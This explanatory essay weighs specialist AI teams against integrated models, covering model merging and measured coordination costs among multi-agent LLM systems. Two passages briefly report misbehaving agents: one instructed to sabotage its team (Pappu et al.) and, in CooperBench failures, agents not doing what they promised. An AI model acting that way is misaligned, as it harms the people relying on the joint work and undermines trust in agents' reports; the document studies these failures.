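Here f is a problem, meaning a rule that gives every option a value. The sum runs over all possible problems with a given finite set of options and values. The algorithm has tried m different options, and d is the list of values it found. All algorithms therefore do equally well on average across all possible problems.

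For example, suppose a field has ten plots, and each either contains gold or doesn't, which makes 1,024 possible patterns. One prospector always digs next to the last find, and another always digs far from it. Whatever they have found so far, any undug plot contains gold in half of the patterns that remain possible. So averaged over all 1,024 patterns, both find the same amount of gold in the same number of digs.

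Real gold tends to lie in veins, so a prospector does better by digging near earlier finds. The theorem weights every possible pattern equally, and most patterns are random scatter that no method could exploit. It does not apply to an average over the problems people actually have, which share much structure. An algorithm that exploits this structure can beat another on all of those problems and do worse only on problems nobody will ever face.

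The theorem doesn't favour specialists either. Averaged over all possible problems, a protein specialist does no better than blind guessing, and neither does a team. Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem mainly to reject definitions of general intelligence that cover every computable task, which is a fair objection. They add that a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves none for each. That argument doesn't apply to the card game, which needs only four skills.

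### Merging specialists into one model

AI companies now often train specialists first and then combine them, which makes interference easier to measure. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one way to do this in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025):

1. Make copies of one base model and train each copy in a single domain, such as mathematics, programming or web search. This uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.
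2. Have each specialist write example answers in its own domain.
3. Train one model on all the examples.
4. Give that model more reinforcement learning, with the domains mixed together.

Training one model to imitate another is called *distillation*. DeepSeek says its model is only marginally worse than the specialists after step 3, and that the gap is effectively gone after step 4. It doesn't report the size of the gap at either step.

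Xiaomi's researchers did. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, start the same way, with separate specialists trained from a shared model. But the model that will combine their skills, the student, doesn't study answers that the specialists wrote. It writes its own, and the specialist for that subject shows how it would have continued at every point. Training then reduces the difference

D = Σ s(v) · ln(s(v) / t(v)),

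where s(v) is the probability that the student gives to a possible next word v, and t(v) is the specialist's. If the student rates two words 50–50 and the specialist rates them 90–10, D is 0.51. If the student moves to 80–20, D falls to 0.04. The student gets feedback on every word instead of one reward at the end, and the feedback concerns the kind of mistakes it really makes.

Ma and colleagues compared this with other methods for three skills: mathematics, following instructions and repairing software. They measured how much of the specialists' improvement over the shared model each method kept.

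| How the skills are combined | Share of the specialists' gain kept |
|---|---|
| Train one model on all three together | 88% |
| Train one model on one skill after another | 78% |
| Imitate answers that the specialists wrote | 82% |
| Average the specialists' parameters | 33% |
| Add up the specialists' changes to the parameters | 86% |
| Have the specialists correct the student's own answers | 94% |

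Skills interfere with each other most clearly when a model learns them in sequence. One model learned to follow instructions, then to do mathematics, then to repair software. It kept 98% of its gain in following instructions but only 57% of its gain in mathematics, and its mathematics got worse while it learned to repair software.

With Xiaomi's method, the student scored about one percentage point below each specialist. In software repair, it solved 50.4% of the tasks and the specialist solved 51.2%. That is a difference of four tasks out of 500, and each model was tested only once, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

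The results were less even when Xiaomi used the method on its large model.

| Task | Before merging | Specialist | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

In web research, the merged model kept less than a third of the specialist's gain. In creative writing, where it had no specialist to learn from, its score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. These two results contradict Xiaomi's claim that merging preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all domains.

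The losses are still mostly small compared with what a team might lose to coordination. In the break-even calculation, an integrated agent needed 92% of the specialists' level in four skills to match a team that lost 10% at each of three handoffs. The merged model reached 88% of the specialist's score in web research and about 99% or more in the other three tasks. The comparison is rough because benchmark scores aren't the same as the skill levels in that calculation.

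### Specialists that have drifted apart

Merging works best when the specialists are still similar. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist, which served as the student's teacher, with a larger and better model that didn't come from the same starting point. The student scored 65.3% on the 2026 version of the mathematics contest with the original teacher but 51.6% with the better one, which is lower than before the merging began. With a different version of the training formula, the score fell below 1%. The new teacher would have written such different answers that its corrections were little use to the student.

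Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, found a milder form of the same problem at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Their six specialists did share a starting point but had gone through much longer separate training. The plain method kept only 30% of their average gain, and it left the student worse than before at the company's multi-step business tasks. Kuaishou's improved method kept 97%. Among other changes, it

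- starts from an average of all the models' parameters, so that the student is closer to every specialist
- uses questions that a specialist can answer and the student can't
- gives each specialist equal influence, however long its answers are
- adds a frozen copy of the student as another teacher, to protect what it already knows.

The two methods, at 30% and 97%, end up only 2.4 points apart, because the starting model averaged 70.1 and the specialists 73.7. Most of the tests are also internal to the company, so outsiders can't repeat them. But interference seems to depend at least partly on how developers merge the skills, and they are getting better at it.

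Many developers now work this way. DeepSeek-V4 replaces its predecessor's mixed reinforcement learning with corrections from more than ten specialists. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve. Each question goes to only one specialist, so adding specialists doesn't increase the computation they use during merging, though each one still has to be trained. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the other models that use the method. Image generators have a similar problem. In *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026), a model trained on mixed tasks was good at all of them but fell short of what was possible on some, so its developers added training from specialists.

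The merged model can also be a better starting point for new specialists, so specialisation can be a stage in building an integrated system. Ma and colleagues retrained their mathematics and instruction specialists from the merged model and merged them again, which raised the merged model's share of the original gain from 94% to 99%.

### A general model and a contest specialist

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a specialist with general models. OpenAI built the specialist by giving o1, a general model trained to reason at length, extra training in programming and handwritten contest strategies, such as producing many solutions and choosing which to submit. On Codeforces, a site that rates competitive programmers, o1 had a rating of 1,673 and the specialist reached 2,214. The newer general model o3 reached 2,724 without the handwritten strategies.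 On the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, the specialist placed near the middle of the human field under the contest's rules, while o3 scored well enough for a gold medal.

Specialisation clearly helped, because the specialist beat the general model it came from, but it helped less than the next round of general progress. However, o3 had much more training than the specialist, and a specialist built from o3 might have done better still. That difference matters for judging whether breadth itself hurts performance, though it may not matter to a buyer choosing between last year's specialist and this year's general model.

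### Choosing the right skill

In an online debate about superhuman AI, one participant objected that a system with every human expertise would have to know which specialties to draw on at each moment, or it might be overwhelmed by millions of irrelevant connections. He suggested that some geniuses may have succeeded because they happened to know the right things and little else that could distract them. Another participant replied that a system could be superhuman without having every expertise, as long as it combined more of them than any person can.

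Pairs of specialties multiply as fast as Brooks's channels between workers, so a system with 1,000 specialties can't examine every pair for every problem. Whether this is a serious difficulty depends on how well the system can ignore the useless pairs.

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested this on a small scale. She first turned teams of AI agents into single agents. In one team, which solved school mathematics problems, one agent broke each problem into steps, a second did the calculations and a third checked them. Li rewrote these roles as skills, each with a short description and instructions, and had one agent use them all in a single call to the model.

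According to Li, a single agent can fully reproduce a team only if three conditions hold:

- The agents can work in sequence without losing anything.
- They share everything they have seen, with no private information.
- They all use the same underlying model.

A pipeline meets these conditions, and so does a writer who exchanges drafts with a critic. A debate between opponents doesn't, and neither does a group that makes several independent attempts and keeps the best. The conditions therefore leave out some of the main reasons for having a team, including specialists built on different models and the variety that Singer and Garzino Demo value.

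| Task | Team's accuracy | Single agent's accuracy | Fewer tokens | Less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94% | 92% | 56% | 29% |
| Writing code | 100% | 100% | 47% | 59% |
| Questions that need several facts | 84% | 88% | 58% | 61% |

On average, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes) and took 50% less time. Most of the saving came from not repeating the task and earlier results to each agent. The accuracy score for writing code means very little, because Li checked only whether the code had valid syntax, not whether it worked. The other two results are more useful, though they come from easy tasks and a small model, GPT-4o-mini.

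These agents had only three or four skills. Li then gave GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o lists of 5 to 200 invented skills and asked them to pick the right one for a task. Both were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li fitted the results with the curve

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ),

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a short list, κ is the number of skills at which accuracy falls to half of α, and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, κ was about 92 and γ was 1.72. With α at about 0.97, the curve gives 90% for 20 skills, 72% for 50, 45% for 100 and 20% for 200. Li describes this as a sudden change at a critical size, like water freezing, but her own curve falls smoothly.

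The more choices a project needs, the more likely it is that at least one will be wrong. With four independent choices, all four would be right about 66% of the time with 20 skills and 27% of the time with 50.

Accuracy fell mainly when skills were similar. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When Li added one similar skill for each existing one, such as computing an average next to computing a sum, accuracy fell by 7 to 30 percentage points. With two similar skills for each, it fell by 17 to 63 points. GPT-4o was less affected than the smaller model, choosing correctly 70% of the time compared with 37% when ten skills each had two similar ones. Longer instructions for each skill made no clear difference.

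Accuracy improved when the models chose a group of skills first and then a skill within it. With 60 or more skills, GPT-4o-mini went from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o from about 63% to 72%. Oddly, the smaller model ended up ahead. The test also counted some harmless choices as errors. For example, a model that picked "Calculate Sum" when the test expected "Compute Total" would still have added up the numbers correctly.

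Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the exact limits are probably out of date. GPT-4o's better results with similar skills suggest that stronger models can manage longer lists. Li suggests that a team with specialised routers may do better when there are very many skills. But a router has to choose among specialists from their descriptions, which is much the same problem. The parents in Becker and Murphy's example, who don't know which doctor their child needs, also face it. The difficulty of selection is a disadvantage for an integrated agent only if choosing among its own skills is harder than choosing among colleagues.

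### Using skills together

Tests of merged models mostly measure one skill at a time, so a model could match every specialist on that specialist's test and still fail at a task that needs two skills together. Hanson similarly noted that polymaths have to integrate what they know as well as learn it.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) designed *Skill-Mix* to test this. They listed about a hundred language skills and about a hundred topics. The test picks a few skills and a topic at random, and the model has to write a short text on the topic that uses all the skills. For example, the model might have to write a few sentences about gardening that contain a metaphor, a false lead and a valid deduction.

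A hundred skills make about 75 million sets of five, and pairing each set with each of a hundred topics gives about 7.5 billion possible tasks. No training data could contain examples of them all. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, while smaller models had trouble with fewer. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 could combine skills in ways it had never seen.

In a follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), some of the same researchers trained two small models on texts that combined up to three skills. The models got better at combining four and five skills, and at combining skills that had not appeared in this training. If this holds more generally, combining skills is partly a skill in itself, and a developer doesn't have to train a system on every combination.

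A short text is an easy case, though, because the test tells the model which skills to use, and the metaphor doesn't have to change to fit the deduction. In the card game, the rules do have to change to fit the printing costs.

*ConceptMix* (2024) applied the idea to image generators and found that they did much worse as the number of required features grew. Some of that decline would happen even if combining features added no difficulty, because small chances of failure compound, as in Kremer's model. Lower scores are a sign of trouble with composition itself only if the model does worse than its success rates on the separate skills would predict.

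## Measured coordination costs among AI agents

A developer can divide skills among several agents that exchange messages. Each agent then has fewer skills to choose from, but the team has coordination costs. Researchers can measure these costs more cleanly than in human teams because they can run the same model alone and in a team on the same task, so the results don't reflect differences between those who work alone and those who work in teams.

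### Why the budgets must be equal

A team of AI agents may beat a single agent only because it uses more computation. Suppose an agent solves a problem half the time, its attempts are independent, and a correct answer is easy to recognise. Five agents that each try once will solve the problem 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵) even if they never communicate, and so will one agent that tries five times. An *equal-budget comparison* removes this advantage by giving the single agent and the team the same total computation.

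In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends several others to search in parallel. The system did about 90% better than a single agent on the company's internal test. But Anthropic said that such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents use about four times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. According to *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), Anthropic attributes much of the apparent advantage of teams to extra computation. That computation may be worth paying for when a question is valuable, but the 90% improvement is weak evidence that dividing the work helps.

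Whether budgets are equal also depends on which tokens are counted. If five agents each read the same 10,000-token brief, the team has read 50,000 tokens before it starts. Tran and Kiela count only *thinking tokens*, which a model uses to reason before it answers, so their budgets exclude this repeated reading.

### What messages can lose

Tran and Kiela argue that a single agent should do at least as well as a team with the same budget. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that team members pass to each other. If the messages depend only on C and chance, then

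I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is the *data processing inequality*. An agent that can see C could write the same messages to itself and then answer as its teammate would have, so the lowest possible error rate with C can't be higher than with M.

The inequality describes the best possible use of C, but real models overlook things in long texts, so a model may answer better from a one-page summary than from the thousand pages behind it, even though the summary contains no more information. The argument also assumes that everything in the messages comes from C. A specialist with different training or access to different files can add information that the single agent lacks. The argument therefore applies to copies of one model that start with the same information, and it has little bearing on real specialists.

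Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that need a chain of facts, such as who was mayor of the city where a certain author was born. They set a limit on thinking tokens and divided it among each team's members. The table gives the average share of correct answers across the four models and two sets of questions.

| Arrangement | Limit of 100 tokens | Limit of 1,000 | Limit of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
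| One agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Agents that take one step each, in sequence | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Agents that take separate subtasks in parallel | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Agents with different roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Two agents that debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Independent attempts with a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, neither a single agent nor a team can reason usefully. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent scores at least three percentage points higher than every team. With 10,000 tokens, three of the five teams nearly match it.

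Much of the teams' disadvantage at 1,000 tokens probably comes from dividing the budget rather than from losing information. A single agent gains little from more than 1,000 tokens, but four agents with different roles get only 250 each at that limit, which is too few. At a limit of 10,000, they get 2,500 each, which is plenty. The agents that work in sequence still trail by 3.9 points at the highest limit, which is better evidence that information is lost when agents pass messages.

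The agents didn't have to use their full budgets. On the harder set of questions, with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed about 260 per question when working alone and about 530 when working as a sequential team. Google's accounting of these tokens is only approximate, but the team seems to have done worse than the single agent despite thinking more.

In the records of the models' reasoning, the sequential team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, which may explain why it did worse. Sometimes this led the team to an answer that the single agent had missed, but more often the team drifted away from the question. Of 1,175 questions, only the team was right on 72 and only the single agent was right on 124. Overall, the single agent got 33% right and the team got 29%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either of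 them had it would have raised the score to 39%, so a second line of reasoning can help if somebody can tell which answer is correct.

### Six kinds of work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied agents that use tools over many steps. They tried nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in five arrangements:

- one agent
- *independent* agents, whose outputs a program joins together without comparing them
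- a *centralised* team, in which a coordinator hands out the work and checks the results
- a *decentralised* team, whose members debate until they agree
- a *hybrid* team, which has a coordinator but also lets workers message each other.

One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. The table shows each team's result relative to the single agent's on five of the benchmarks.

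| Work | One agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

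On the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks, independent agents did 1.7% better than one agent and centralised teams did 19.2% worse. Across all six benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse than one agent on average.

Financial research divides easily. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the companies' filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these tasks in turn, and in the records Kim and colleagues examined, it didn't search widely enough.

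The planning tasks are sequential. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six stones into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, one check the inventory and one do the crafting, although looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory. Dividing the work this way makes little sense, so the planning results mostly show how performance suffers when a team is forced on a job that doesn't need one. The −70.0% result came from independent agents, which send each other no messages, so its likely causes are the divided budget and the crude way of joining the results.

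It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues say they matched reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. But they also report that a single agent had about five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as a hybrid team with nearly the same success rate. The hybrid team must therefore have used nearly five times as many tokens. By the same calculation, centralised teams used about three times as many as the single agent. Perhaps these higher totals include messages and repeated instructions that the matching left out. If so, some of the 80.8% gain in financial research may have come from extra computation, as with Anthropic's system.

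### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend not to help once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, since a team has less room to improve on a strong agent. Raising a 34.9% success rate to 100% would nearly triple it, while raising a 62.9% rate to 100% would increase it by 59%.

The threshold comes from a formula they fitted to all 260 results. In it, the effect of extra agents is proportional to

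0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. However, the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second number is exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

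The rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%) on software repair and command-line tasks. Office tasks are an exception, because decentralised teams did slightly better than the single agent even though it already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but their own checks give it weaker support. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark resemble each other. After Kim and colleagues accounted for this similarity, the only clear effect was that agent systems do better on tasks where a single agent also does better. That is unsurprising, and it doesn't show that extra agents help less on those tasks. They describe the evidence for that claim as a directional pattern rather than a confirmed effect. The 45% figure is therefore a reasonable rule of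 thumb but not a precise limit.

### Errors, and what the formula can predict

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records, not how many more mistakes the agents make. The number of failed tasks differs much less. They report that teams fail about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Their average success rates are 46.6% for one agent, 37.0% for independent agents and 46.3% for centralised teams, so independent agents fail about 1.2 times as often as a single agent and centralised teams about 1.0 times as often.

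Independent agents probably do worst because nobody compares their answers. Taking a majority vote might have worked much better than only joining the outputs together. In the fitted formula, error amplification had no clear effect on performance once the other factors were included.

The full formula fits weakly, with a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in results held back during fitting. A much simpler formula, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, has an R² of 0.360. The full formula has 20 parameters instead of four, and the 16 extra parameters raise R² by only 0.013. On the AIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters, the full formula scores worst of the four versions that Kim and colleagues compare.

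Kim and colleagues also report that the formula picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of held-back cases, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a formula that uses only the models' ability. Those cases came from the same six benchmarks used to fit the formula, which makes the task easier. If centralised teams did best in financial research with eight models, they will probably do best with a ninth. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, the formula predicted success rates there poorly.

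### How costs grow with the team

Agents in larger teams need more turns to finish a task. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

where n is the number of agents. It gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six. Doubling the team therefore nearly triples the turns, while Brooks's count of channels would rise fivefold, from 3 to 15. The curve smooths over large differences between arrangements, because independent agents took 11.4 turns and decentralised ones 26.1 in teams of the same size.

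As in Becker and Murphy's model, teams seem to have a best size. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five agents when a coordinator ran the team, and its decentralised teams peaked at a smaller size than Flash's.

### Two programmers with the same model

Coordination costs are easiest to see when two agents change the same thing. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks in real open-source projects. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program, and the features usually required changes to overlapping code. The agents could message each other at any time, but they worked on separate copies of the program and each saw only its own assignment. Software then merged their changes and tested both features. For comparison, a single agent added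 both features.

Pairs of agents that used GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent with the same model. The pairs did worse even though each agent could take up to 100 actions, which gave a pair twice as many in total. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. On the easiest tasks, agents could spare the effort to coordinate, and on the hardest, even a single agent usually failed.

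Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. They reduced the number of conflicting edits but made no significant difference to success. In one case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. Their changes merged cleanly, but the program didn't work. Early planning did help avoid conflicts, which occurred in 29.4% of cases when an agent's first message contained a plan and 51.5% when it didn't.

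Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures to find their causes. In 42% of them, an agent knew what its partner was doing but acted as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. In the remaining 26%, communication failed, for instance because an agent never answered a direct question.

On 46 of the tasks, the success rate was 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought another feature to add, the rate would fall somewhat anyway, because every feature has to work. But that effect alone would lower it only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four, which is less than the measured decline.

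The experiment probably overstates how much coordination would hurt a well-organised team, because the agents couldn't look at each other's code. Khatua and colleagues suspect this matters because developers train models to distrust claims they can't check, and here each agent had to trust its partner's claims. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should send each other exact pieces of code instead of assurances.

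Cemri and colleagues (2025) identified 14 ways in which teams of AI agents fail, a classification that Kim and colleagues also use. The failures fall into three groups: poor specification of the task or the roles, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Most of the failures in *CooperBench* are misalignment between agents, which a single agent avoids. A single agent can still misunderstand its assignment or fail to check its work, so only some of the 14 failures count as coordination costs.

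### Assigned roles and real specialists

Most of these experiments used copies of one model. A developer can tell one copy that it is a sceptic and another that it is a fact-finder, but both still have the same knowledge and abilities. Experiments on such a team can show whether dividing the work helps, but not what specialists add, because any member could do any other's job.

*ABSTRAL* (Song, Yue and Pang, 2026) presents a system that designs teams of agents automatically. It analyzes failed attempts at bank-service tasks and creates new roles, such as an agent for credit applications and another for currency exchange. Every role used the same model, GPT-4o. Teams had 20 turns for each task. About a quarter of their turns produced an action, and the rest went to passing work between agents. Teams ran out of turns on 66% of tasks.

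Even so, the best team of six completed 70% of 40 tasks, compared with 50% for a single agent in the same software, and the team completed 66% of a further 94 tasks. Roles may not explain all of this gain, because the system also wrote dozens of banking rules while searching for a good team, such as checking who owns an account before changing its balance. A single agent with those rules might have improved too. Other researchers had measured GPT-4o at 59% on the benchmark, using simpler software that wastes fewer turns, so the team's real advantage may be smaller.

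Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on web research. Compared with teams made up only of the stronger model, mixed teams with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2.0 points higher. They also found that a strong model was more useful as a worker than as a coordinator, which fits poorly with Drexler's picture of the large general model as a specialist in coordination. But these teams had little to gain from their variety, because they combined strong and weak models rather than specialists, and a weaker model is worse at most things and better at few.

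*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing specialists. In some experiments, only certain agents had the relevant information. For example, four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck, and one of them had the coastguard's expert advice. Other experiments combined models with different training, such as versions of Claude and GPT, in teams chosen so that their members differed in ability. The agents discussed each problem for four rounds and then voted.

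They compared each team with its best member, using

gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score.

The gap is how far a team scores below its best member, as a percentage of that member's score. If the best member scores 80 and the team scores 60, the gap is 25%. On five difficult benchmarks, with 100 problems from each, the gap ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%. The teams scored lower than their best members even though four agents in a long discussion use far more computation than one expert answering alone.

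The teams' main problem was using expertise rather than finding it. Teams improved only modestly when Pappu and colleagues told them who the expert was. The other agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and their own, more so in larger teams. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that human groups usually perform as well as their expert once they know who it is, so people seem able to avoid this loss. Compromising did help when one agent was instructed to sabotage the team, because the others diluted its bad advice too and performance hardly suffered.

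Part of the gap may come from the vote, since three non-experts can outvote one expert. A team that let the expert decide would avoid this problem, but it would gain little from its other members.

The comparison is limited because most of the benchmark questions need only one member's knowledge, so the ideal team asks the right member each time. This is the maximum form, in which the best skill is enough. In a joint requirement such as the card game, no specialist can do well alone, and a team can easily beat its best member and still lose to an integrated agent. The hidden-profile tasks are more relevant because each member has facts that the others need. Pappu and colleagues cite a set of 65 such tasks on which leading models, much like people, failed to combine their facts.

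A direct test would merge several real specialists into one model, as Xiaomi does, then give the merged model and the original team of specialists the same joint task and budget. Neither Pappu and colleagues nor the researchers who used copies of one model did this.

### Work that suits a team

Dividing work among agents helps most when the task is a search through many separate places, as in financial research and Anthropic's system. The agents need to agree on little while they search, and afterward someone only has to combine their findings. They also finish sooner than one agent that searches each place in turn, even if they use the same amount of computation.

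Agents in a team can also check each other's work, which reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average and by 31.4% in financial research in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Coordinators were especially good at noticing when an agent had forgotten something it needed. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, teams that debated performed most consistently. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions, they scored three to five percentage points above the single agent at every token limit from 500 up, although the differences were within the margin of error.

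The benefit of debate may come from having several answers rather than from the discussion. Pappu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues in which voting accounted for nearly all the gains from debate. One agent could get the same benefit by answering several times and taking a vote.

Checking works less well when the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. If two agents are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong only 4% of the time. If they run on the same model and half of their mistakes are ones that every copy would make, both are wrong about 11% of the time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, lists such correlated failures among the drawbacks of using several agents. This is one reason to prefer a checker built on a different model, which a single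 agent can't provide for itself.

Some jobs also involve more material than one agent can use well. Tran and Kiela simulated this by corrupting the text they gave a small model. When they replaced 30% of the words with random ones, the single agent did better than the sequential team, but at 70% the team did better. The team also overtook the single agent when they blanked words out, but not when they deleted them. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it. A team therefore seems to help when good information is hard to tell from bad, but a long text alone may not give it an advantage.

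When the material doesn't fit into one context, a single agent loses the advantage of seeing everything at once. It has to divide the work, as multiple agents do, and its notes to itself can lose information just as messages between agents can.

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better. When Tran and Kiela compared several versions of Gemini without a token limit, better models improved the results of both single agents and teams, but the single agent was usually still slightly ahead. Khatua and colleagues think training could make agents better teammates, since agents in some successful runs already do useful things such as agreeing on exact boundaries. Zhu and Cai, who cover research through August 2026, still cite equal-budget comparisons as a reason to doubt some of the reported gains from teams.

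If the 45% rule is roughly right, teams will stop being useful for many of today's tasks as single agents improve. But developers will also move on to harder tasks, where even a strong agent fails more than half the time, and teams may help with those if the work divides well.
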